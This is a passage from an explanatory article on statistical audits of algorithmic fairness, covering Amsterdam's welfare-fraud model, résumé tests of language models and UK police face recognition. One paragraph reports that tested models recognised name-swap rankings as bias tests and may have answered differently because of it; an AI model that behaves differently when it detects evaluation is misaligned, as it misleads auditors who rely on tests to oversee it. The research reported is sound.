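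For smaller groups, Tang and colleagues find the same broad pattern as Cherian and Candès. The PPV for Black men under 25 is at least 8 points above the White rate, and for White women under 25 it is at least 15 points below the overall average. The methods agree, but they don't independently confirm the pattern because they were all applied to ProPublica's data. The limits are correct 90% of the time for each group on its own, with no correction for the number of groups. In a chart of 20 such limits, two could be wrong on average, and the most extreme ones are more likely to be wrong. One of the most extreme, a deficit of at least 12 points for White women over 45, is based on 27 people.

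## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam audited its risk model before the model affected anyone, whereas Broward County was already using COMPAS when ProPublica audited it. Amsterdam corrected a disparity by nationality, then audited the corrected model on live welfare applications. In the live audit the disparities were reversed, and the city abandoned the project.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the experiment with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint article is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports describes the methods in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so, as Lighthouse Reports explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists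 wrote tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. When the city re-ran parts of its own analysis for the journalists, it could not exactly reproduce its earlier results.

### What the model scored

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs an investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser.

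The city designed the model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

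The developers left out sex, nationality and age, but other information can stand in for them. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026), an article on a new Dutch guide to such systems, gives the example of an algorithm that flags people who often pay in cash, a habit more common in some cultures than others.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so any bias in whom caseworkers investigated or how they judged those people could pass into the model. The training data was also unrepresentative, because more than half of the cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

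### Choosing a measure

Lighthouse tested the model on sex, age (with cut-offs at 30, 40 and 50), Dutch nationality, Western nationality, and full-time and part-time parenthood. It gives these results for the original model by nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, among all applicants** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Wrongly flagged, among all applicants** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
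| **Wrongly flagged, among those flagged** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one for Dutch applicants. (The city calls the last measure the false discovery rate, but it concerns the model's flags, not an audit's findings. It is 1 minus the PPV.)

The city prioritized the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the last measure because that measure concerns how efficient the flags are rather than how much they burden vulnerable groups.

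The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) recommends that developers compare wrong flags when a model's intervention hurts people, as a fraud investigation does. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because it requires only the size of each group and the number of wrong flags. To calculate the false positive rate, in the third row, the city would also have to find out how many of the applications it never investigated were in order.

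But the handbook also advises developers to look for other methods if they don't trust the labels in their data. The city admitted to Lighthouse that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so by the city's own handbook, any measure based on wrong flags was a doubtful choice.

### The first disparity and the repair

In May 2022 the city's analysts examined the original model's results on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

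The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before deploying a model. The caseworkers' errors went in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

To repair the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

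Suppose the training data contain 500 Western and 500 non-Western cases, and that 200 of the Western and 300 of the non-Western cases are investigation-worthy. In a common version of the method, each investigation-worthy Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each other Western case as about 0.83, which gives a weighted total of 250 for each label. The two weights are swapped for non-Western cases, which gives the same totals. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model gains less from information that stands in for nationality.

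After the repair, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share on the test data. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications to investigate. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. However, the city had tried to correct only the disparities by nationality, and the disparity against men remained.

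### The live pilot

The city ran the repaired model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a comparison the city had not made.

Accounts of the model's performance differ. Lighthouse reports that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the final evaluation found better performance and fewer false positives, but calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

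Whether the 22% gap could be chance depends on how many men and women were in the pilot and how many of each the model wrongly flagged. The articles give the ratio and the approximate total but not these counts, which Lighthouse keeps in a dataset with its code. They also don't give the size of the gap by nationality. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, the p-value would depend on how common wrong flags were:

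| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 0.34 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 0.03 |
| 30% | 36.6% | 0.005 |

The gap between men and women is statistically significant on its own only if the model wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants or more. With a Bonferroni correction for the eight groups Lighthouse tested, the significance threshold falls to 0.05/8 ≈ 0.006, and the model would have to have wrongly flagged nearly a third. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, rightly or wrongly. The pilot model flagged more, but unless it flagged several times as many, chance remains a plausible explanation for the gap.

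The reversal has other possible explanations. The repair may have overcorrected, the live applicants may have differed from those in the test data, and part of the original success may have been luck. Lighthouse suspects that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for real applicants, so the model flagged too many people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but Lighthouse doubts that the low cut-off explains why wrong flags now fell more heavily on Dutch applicants.

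### How a repair can move a disparity

A repair changes who gets wrong flags, and those people belong to other groups too. Imagine 900 applicants, a third of them non-Western and a third of them parents. The repair leaves the total number of wrong flags at 120:

| | Applicants | Wrong flags before | Wrong flags after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Western, no children** | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| **Western, children** | 200 | 20 | 40 |
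| **Non-Western, no children** | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| **Non-Western, children** | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Before the repair, the model wrongly flags 10% of Western and 20% of non-Western applicants, but the same share of parents and non-parents, 13.3%. Afterwards it wrongly flags 13.3% of each nationality group, but 20% of parents and 10% of non-parents. This could happen if the new weights made the model rely less on information linked to nationality and more on, say, housing situation, which is linked to having children.

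Lighthouse found something similar in the real model. Among people who needed no investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than non-parents to be flagged, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. Auditors who checked only nationality would have missed the wider gap and judged the reweighting a success.

A repair can also move a disparity from one measure to another. In the first table, the city could have equalised the false positive share by cutting wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants from 17.7% of the group to 13.7%. If nothing else changed, the other three gaps would become:

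| | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, among all applicants** | 18 points | 14 points |
| **Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation** | 18 points | 8 points |
| **Wrongly flagged, among those flagged** | 6 points | 12 points |

The last gap doubles, to the disadvantage of Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications would still have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch ones, even with equal false positive shares. Only 40% of the non-Dutch group needed no investigation, against 53% of the Dutch group, so wrongly flagging the same share of each group affects a larger proportion of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation.

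Lighthouse did find that the gap in the last measure grew substantially after the real repair. It compares the problem to whack-a-mole, saying that reducing one disparity always increases another. This claim is stronger than the impossibility theorems from the COMPAS debate, which rule out closing every gap at once but allow a more accurate model to narrow several together.

### Repeated audits

Lighthouse requested results for eight groups, in three datasets, before and after the repair. That makes 48 comparisons per measure, and 192 across the four measures in the first table. If no real disparities existed, tests at a significance level of 0.05 would still produce, on average, 2.4 false findings in the 48 comparisons and 9.6 in the 192.

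Each further round of repair requires a new audit of every group, since it could affect any of them. If the eight comparisons were independent, an audit of a fair model would have a 34% chance of at least one false finding, rising to 71% over three rounds. The true figures are probably lower because the groups overlap, but developers could easily spend a round repairing a disparity that doesn't exist and create a real one in the process.

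Repeated audits can also wrongly clear a model. Suppose a model has a real disparity that each audit has a 50% chance of detecting, and the developers' repairs have no effect. If they keep repairing the model and auditing it on new data until an audit finds nothing, they have an 87.5% chance of a clean result within three audits. If they then report only the last audit, readers could conclude that the model has no disparity.

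Developers can limit both problems by deciding in advance how many rounds to run and correcting for all of them. With eight groups and three rounds, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/24, or about 0.002. They should also keep a fresh sample for the final audit and require evidence that each gap is within a tolerance, as Cherian and Candès do for their certificates. Amsterdam's pilot supplied fresh data, and without it the city would have kept believing the repair had worked.

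None of these audits covered intersectional groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that even if the repair removed bias against migrants overall, the model could still discriminate against migrant women, and then against migrant women in certain postcodes. Combining only the attributes that Lighthouse tested (two sexes, four age bands, three nationality categories and three kinds of parental status) gives 72 groups, with an average of about 22 people each in the pilot. De Zwart was right that such biases would be hard to detect, and reweighting for all 72 groups would mostly have fitted the model to noise.

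### The decision to stop

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised them to stop. It considered the use of age to predict fraud discriminatory, and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but carried on. The objection about proportionality did not depend on comparing groups, so making the model fairer could not have resolved it.

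After the pilot, project manager Paul de Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, an audit would need about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pilot's pace, the city would have received roughly 4,000 to 6,400 in a year. That might have been just enough for the comparison by sex, but only if the team did not change the model, because each refinement would have produced a new model to audit.

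Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 because, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not meet its condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot showing enormous bias. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

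No audit can establish fairness with certainty, so the condition would have ruled out any model, however fair. Stopping was still defensible, since the city had no good evidence that the model was fair and conflicting evidence about whether it was useful. But with a stated tolerance for disparity, the team could have worked out how much data it needed and whether the project was worth continuing.

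### The caseworkers

When the city ended the project, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that this was also a decision to use a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory, but she did not see that as a reason to add an algorithm.

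Berkers and Chen are right that a model's disparities mean little without a comparison to the process it would replace. According to Lighthouse, the city lost the chance to make that comparison during the pilot because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The city's earlier finding about caseworkers needs the same scrutiny as the findings about the model, because the articles report its direction but not the counts needed to rule out chance.

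The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 letter to its council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This is better than studying past investigations alone, because random checks also show how often people who arouse no suspicion have something wrong with their claims. The city could then estimate each group's base rate and the share of problems that caseworkers miss. But it would need many checks. If 3% of cases were fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find about 30, spread across all the groups the city wanted to compare.

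## Résumé tests of language models

Amsterdam would have needed about a year of applications to check a single gap between men and women. Auditors of language models rarely lack data, because they can query a model as often as they can afford. In a résumé test, the auditor shows the model copies of the same résumé under different names, such as one distinctively Black and one distinctively White, and compares the answers. Economists developed the method to test human recruiters, as in Kline and colleagues' experiment on 108 employers.

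### Bloomberg's test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2024 the news organisation Bloomberg tested whether two OpenAI models ranked job applicants differently by name. According to the project's data repository, *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024), the reporters used voter records and census data to derive 100 names for each of eight intersectional groups: men and women who were Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. For each of four jobs, they had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés, gave each one a name from a different group, shuffled them and asked the model to rank them. They repeated this 1,000 times per job with new names.

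FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's conclusion that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups enough to "fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination". For the software engineering job, GPT-3.5 ranked Black women's names first 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best-performing group's. That is an impact ratio of 0.64, well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

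But a model that ranked résumés at random would usually fail the four-fifths rule in this test too. On average, each of the eight groups would come first in 12.5% of rankings. Over 1,000 rankings, the group that came first most often would typically do so about 14.1% of the time and the group that came first least often 10.9%, for a ratio of 0.77. The ratio would fall below the rule's threshold of 0.8 in roughly two out of three such tests.

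Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a post for the mock-interview company interviewing.io, objected that Bloomberg had not tested for chance. Lerner applied a chi-squared test to Bloomberg's published counts. This test measures how far the eight counts are, taken together, from the expected 125 each. The p-values were:

| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Financial analyst** | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |
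| **Software engineer** | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| **HR specialist** | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| **Retail manager** | 0.22 | 0.67 |

In the table, GPT-3.5's results for financial analysts and HR specialists remain significant by a wide margin after a Bonferroni correction for the eight tests. Bloomberg was therefore right about those two jobs, and Lerner was wrong to write that there was no evidence of racial bias in the data.

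The GPT-4 data are too limited to support either side. Suppose a model really put one group first 10% of the time and each of the others about 12.9%. That group's impact ratio would be 0.78, but with 1,000 rankings Lerner's test would detect the disparity only about a third of the time. Lerner acknowledges that 10,000 rankings might have shown bias.

Lerner also argues that the model was less biased than human recruiters, because Black names lost 1.5 percentage points in Bloomberg's data and 2.1 points in Kline and colleagues' experiment. But the model's gap was larger in relative terms, because 1.5 points is 12% of the expected rate of 12.5%, while 2.1 points is 8% of the recruiters' contact rate of about 25%.

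Bloomberg's and Lerner's accounts of GPT-3.5's rankings of software engineers don't agree. If 11% was 36% below the best group's rate, the best group came first about 17% of the time. In 1,000 rankings, that gap would give a p-value of about 0.004 on Lerner's test, not 0.47. Either they used different counts or one of them made an error.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a 2025 experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues, who had five models assess about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names, skills and work histories. The models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. An audit that compared Black and White applicants without separating men from women would have understated the disadvantage to Black men.

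In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of applications for 6,006 real job postings. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.1 percentage points more often for White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Seven of those nine results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models.

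The results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text may explain the reversal. That is plausible, but their evidence about earlier models comes from only one.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable preference in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They wrote applications based on 12 profiles under 40 names, with five names for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, decided whether to shortlist it, and ranked applications in sets of four. Vohra and Ravikiran did the same for loans and medical triage, for a total of 36 planned comparisons.

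None of the 36 comparisons remained statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In lending, Black names received ratings 0.045 points higher than White names, with a p-value of about 0.003, which would have counted as a finding without the correction. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher, and shortlisting rates differed by no more than half a percentage point.

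The fourth audit found a consistent advantage for men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Each of the 12 groups had at least 670 different full names. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

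Keita and colleagues ran 555 tests for each role and applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately within 31 families of comparisons. If there had been no real differences, one or two of those families would still have contained a false finding on average. False findings at that rate can't explain the advantage for men, which was significant in 57 of the 60 combinations of model, role and racial group. Differences by race varied much more between models.

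| Audit | What the models decided | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | Assessment of the résumé | Women, while Black men did worse |
| Gao and colleagues | Phone interview, yes or no | White and male names with GPT-3.5, Black and female names with most later models |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, shortlisting and ranking | No group, after correction |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men |

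### Why the audits disagree

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement, but the task seems to matter too. A DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.1 percentage points when Gao and colleagues asked about interviews. When Keita and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model about salaries, it gave men about 2% more, although the two teams may have used different versions. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which the same models favoured some groups for hiring but assigned them lower salaries.

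The audits also differed in what they changed on the résumé. Gao and colleagues changed only the name. Keita and colleagues also changed the descriptions, using ones such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men and "empathetic" and "people manager" for women. To separate the two effects, they swapped names and descriptions independently on 300 résumés. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimated salary in all four models they could still test, in both roles the models were given. When the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models but had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's advantage for men therefore seems to come mostly from the descriptions, and an auditor who changed only the name could have missed it.

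The prompt can change the size of a gap and perhaps its direction. When Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary on the name alone, the gap grew in eight of ten cases, although the models still received the whole résumé. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

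A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications with names from different racial groups, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so they may have tied the applications because the content was otherwise identical. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to mix applications of different quality. In those rankings, the application listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any they found for race or sex.

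Names may also explain some of the disagreement, because a name can signal education and income as well as race. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's data, leaving out any one name barely changed the results.

### When tiny gaps become significant

Bloomberg's 1,000 rankings were too few to settle the question for GPT-4. With enough queries, however, an auditor can make almost any gap significant. Suppose a model says yes to 50.0% of one group and 50.5% of another. The number of trials per group at which this gap reaches the 5% level is

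n = 1.96² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² ≈ 77,000

The impact ratio is 0.99, so few people would call this adverse impact, but with a million trials per group the gap is statistically significant (z is about 7). Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't prevent this, because the gap passes even the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 comparisons after about 330,000 trials per group.

Pairing the résumés means a test can detect a smaller gap with the same number of résumés. A model that gives the same answer to both names in a pair shows no preference, so Gao and colleagues tested only the pairs with different answers. The model Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in 547 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the Black name in about 354 and the White name in about 193. The gap is only 0.67 percentage points, but its z-score is almost 7.

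It is better to test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, as Tang and colleagues' method does, and some written rules also require a minimum effect. Vohra and Ravikiran used an equivalence test, which, like Cherian and Candès' certificates, requires evidence that a gap is within a margin. They set the margin for ratings at 0.090 points, the size of an advantage for Black claimants in an earlier study of charitable aid. In hiring, the upper end of their 90% interval was 0.084, so they could conclude that any advantage for Black names was below the margin.

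Readers can tell from that margin whether the earlier result carried over to hiring, but not how large a gap would be harmful, which depends partly on scale. If five million people from the disfavoured group applied through the same model and the gap were half a percentage point, 25,000 of them would lose an interview.

### More runs are not more names

Large numbers of queries can also make an audit look more precise than it is. Suppose an auditor uses m names per group and asks about each name k times. If names within a group differ in their true success rates with variance v, and the average rate is p, the standard error of the gap between two groups is roughly

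√( 2 × ( v/m + p(1 − p)/(mk) ) )

Extra runs per name reduce the error from variation between runs, but not the error from testing only a few names. With five names per group, 20,000 runs per name and an average success rate of 50%, an auditor who treats every run as independent will report a standard error of 0.2 percentage points for the gap between two groups. If the success rates of individual names have a standard deviation of five points, the real standard error is 3.2 points. The audit could then report a three-point gap with a z-score above 13, even if the gap came only from which names the auditor happened to pick. Using 100 names per group with ten runs each would reduce the standard error to 2.3 points with a hundredth as many queries.

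The same applies to résumés and jobs. Bloomberg had plenty of names but only eight résumés per job, so more rankings would not have shown whether the results held for other software engineers. Vohra and Ravikiran's 40,726 requests used only 12 profiles in each field, though leaving out any one profile barely changed their results. Keita and colleagues planned nearly 1.5 million requests but averaged the results for each résumé and treated the 2,484 résumés as the sample. This is right because the 12 versions of a résumé are not independent applicants.

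### Choosing the result

With so many possible prompts, groups and measures, an auditor can search for a reassuring result as easily as for an alarming one. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, distinguish between choosing which attributes to report and choosing which fairness measure to use. They trained a model to predict people's use of medical care and compared its results by race on 12 measures. Eight measures indicated bias against Black people and four against White people, so a developer could have supported either claim.

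The 134 attributes tested included race and whether a person was widowed. The model's error rates for the two racial groups differed by 6.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.1. After a Bonferroni correction for all 134 attributes, the interval included zero. Meding and Hagendorff recommend such corrections, which make sense if an auditor searches all 134 attributes for a disparity. But if the auditor was concerned about race from the start, the tests of other attributes are no reason to dismiss the racial difference.

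Developers can also choose a model because it happened to look fair in one sample. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking. They trained four types of model on ten random splits of Boston mortgage data, using a method meant to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points, while the others averaged 9 to 11. In one split, however, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four, so a developer who reported only that split could present it as the fairest model.

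Language models make it easier to produce a misleadingly clean audit, even without intending to deceive. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) points out that results can change with the method of testing, the length of the conversation and the settings that control how random the output is. For example, a developer can test single questions and then release a product that people use for long conversations.

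### Plans and full reports

Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their tests in advance and record every analysis they run. Courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not due to chance, and Black and colleagues argue that companies claiming fairness should meet a similar standard. They also propose that regulators test models on data the developer has not seen and update those data regularly, so that developers can't tune a model to pass.

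Registering an audit plan in advance guards well against searching through groups for a finding, because readers can see which comparisons the auditor intended to make. It does less to settle which fairness measure is right, since a developer can register the measure that makes its model look fairest before the audit starts. Meding and Hagendorff therefore want auditors to justify their choice of measure on ethical grounds.

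A plan can also contain a mistake. Vohra and Ravikiran planned to repeat part of their hiring test with reworded instructions, and one rewording at first seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points. But their schedule had given Black names weaker applications, and when they compared names on the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points. They found the error by checking which applications each group had received, and no correction for multiple tests would have revealed it.

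Another safeguard is to report the results of every reasonable analysis. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes this approach, called multiverse analysis, to prevent fairness hacking. Keita and colleagues analysed their salary data in 48 ways, varying which answers they kept, how they treated extreme values and how they averaged the results. Men were ahead in all 48, so the finding did not depend on which of those options they chose. But every analysis used the same résumés with the same gendered descriptions, so only the separate experiment could show how much those descriptions mattered.

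An audit that finds no disparity also needs evidence that it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings to test whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it estimated one of 0.05 as 0.03, with an interval that included zero. Their null results are therefore weak evidence against gaps that small in triage.

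### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue that no amount of testing could guarantee that a general-purpose language model is fair between groups. Fairness measures such as equal selection rates or equal error rates apply to a particular decision about a particular population. They can be applied to one employer's hiring tool, but not to a general-purpose model, which isn't tied to a particular decision or population.

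The same model can be fair in one place and unfair in another. Suppose it recommends every applicant with a degree. In a city where 40% of men and 40% of women have degrees, the selection rates are equal. In another, where 50% of men and 30% of women have degrees, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can be fair across all populations.

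Different uses also need different information. A lender may want a model to ignore a person's sex, while a doctor may need the model to consider it, so removing the information would help with the first task but harm the second. Anthis and colleagues think current methods are too crude to remove it for only one task, and that there are too many combinations of populations, tasks and attributes for anyone to deal with them all.

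Two fair models can form an unfair system. For example, two models might each accept 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. If applicants must pass both models, and the models accept the same 50 men but opposite halves of the women, 50 men and no women get through.

The argument is persuasive against a universal certificate of fairness, but no auditor needs one. Lechner and colleagues' result also applies to narrow models, which people still audit for the population they serve. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that nobody has measured how far models could satisfy fairness measures in practice. They recommend evaluating models for specific uses, and suggest that AI systems could help carry out the very large number of evaluations required.

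Zollo and colleagues suggest narrowing the problem by testing the decision that affects people. If an employer uses a language model to choose whom to interview, existing law on adverse impact can apply directly, and the auditor can compare selection rates for that job. Zollo and colleagues warn that a more general test can miss the harm, because a model may perform equally well for every group on a standard measure while the system built on it selects fewer Black and Hispanic candidates.

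Résumé tests can also miss disparities caused by a rule applied equally to everyone, because they give every group identical qualifications. A model that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment treats a man and a woman with the same résumé alike, but it will reject more women if more women have taken time off to raise children. Detecting that disparity requires real applications, which are limited in number. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a study of 11 models in which impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers then swapped names on résumés to get more precise results, and found slightly higher ratings for women and racial minorities. Name-swapping tested whether the models treated identical candidates differently, but not whether they would select fewer women or minority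 applicants from a real pool.

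## Police face recognition: small groups and large disparities

Auditors can query a language model thousands of times at little cost, but they have to recruit people to test face recognition. British police mainly use live systems, which compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and retrospective systems, which search a database of custody photos for someone in a CCTV or phone image. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested both kinds of software on largely the same group of about 400 people. In 2023 it reported no significant racial difference in the live software's false matches at the default setting. It later found that the retrospective software had a false match rate of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women.

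### The live test

Live and retrospective systems both score how alike two faces are. A live system reports a match if the score passes a threshold, and a retrospective system can use a threshold too. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes NPL's test of NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. In July and August 2022, 405 people, a mix of acting extras and police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times. NPL ran the video against some 178,000 custody photos of other people. That list was about 20 times longer than any the police had used, so that there would be more errors to study. These are the numbers of people with at least one false match:

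| Threshold | Asian (of 98) | Black (of 111) | White (of 170) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.64** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.62** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **0.60 (default)** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| **0.58** | 4 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| **0.56** | 8 | 22 | 3 | 16 | 17 |

At a threshold of 0.56, 20% of the Black subjects had a false match, compared with 8% of the Asian subjects and 2% of the White subjects. Mansfield reports that this difference is significant. At thresholds of 0.60 and above, he found no significant difference by sex, race or age and concluded that the false matches were equitable.

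For intersectional groups, NPL ran still photos of the same people and scaled the results to a typical Metropolitan Police watchlist of 10,000. The estimated false match rates were:

| | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| **Asian women** | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |
| **Asian men** | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Black women** | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 920 |
| **Black men** | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,000 |
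| **White women** | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |
| **White men** | below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,800 |

All the false matches behind the estimates at 0.60 came from four people (one Black woman, one Black man and two Asian men), so the estimates are less precise than they look.

### What seven errors can show

NPL calls a system equitable if the groups' results are identical, if the difference isn't statistically significant, or if it has no practical consequence. Under the significance criterion, failing to detect a difference counts as evidence of equality. Suppose 3% of Black people and 1% of White people would have a false match at a threshold of 0.60 in the long run. With 111 Black and 170 White subjects, a test would detect that threefold difference only about one time in six. At 0.64 nobody had a false match, but zero out of 111 Black subjects is still compatible with a true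 rate of up to 2.7%.

A higher threshold reduces harm because the police stop fewer people by mistake. With fewer errors, however, it is harder to tell whether they affect all groups equally.

Even the seven errors at 0.60 are hard to reconcile with Mansfield's conclusion. All seven people were aged 21 to 30, an age band that accounted for about a quarter of the walks. If age made no difference, all seven would fall in the same band only about once in 4,000 tests. An exact test for race gives a p-value of about 0.02, since none of the seven was White. After a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons (sex, race and age), the age result is still significant, but the race result falls just short of significance. Mansfield does not name the test he used for false matches.

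The same issue arises with how often the software recognised people who were on the watchlist. At 0.60 it recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time, with a p-value of 0.051. NPL's criterion classes that as equitable, although the data are compatible with any gap from about zero to 14 percentage points. Mansfield notes that NPL ran many tests and did not correct for them. A correction would have made it easier for the software to pass, because NPL counts a non-significant gap as a sign of fairness.

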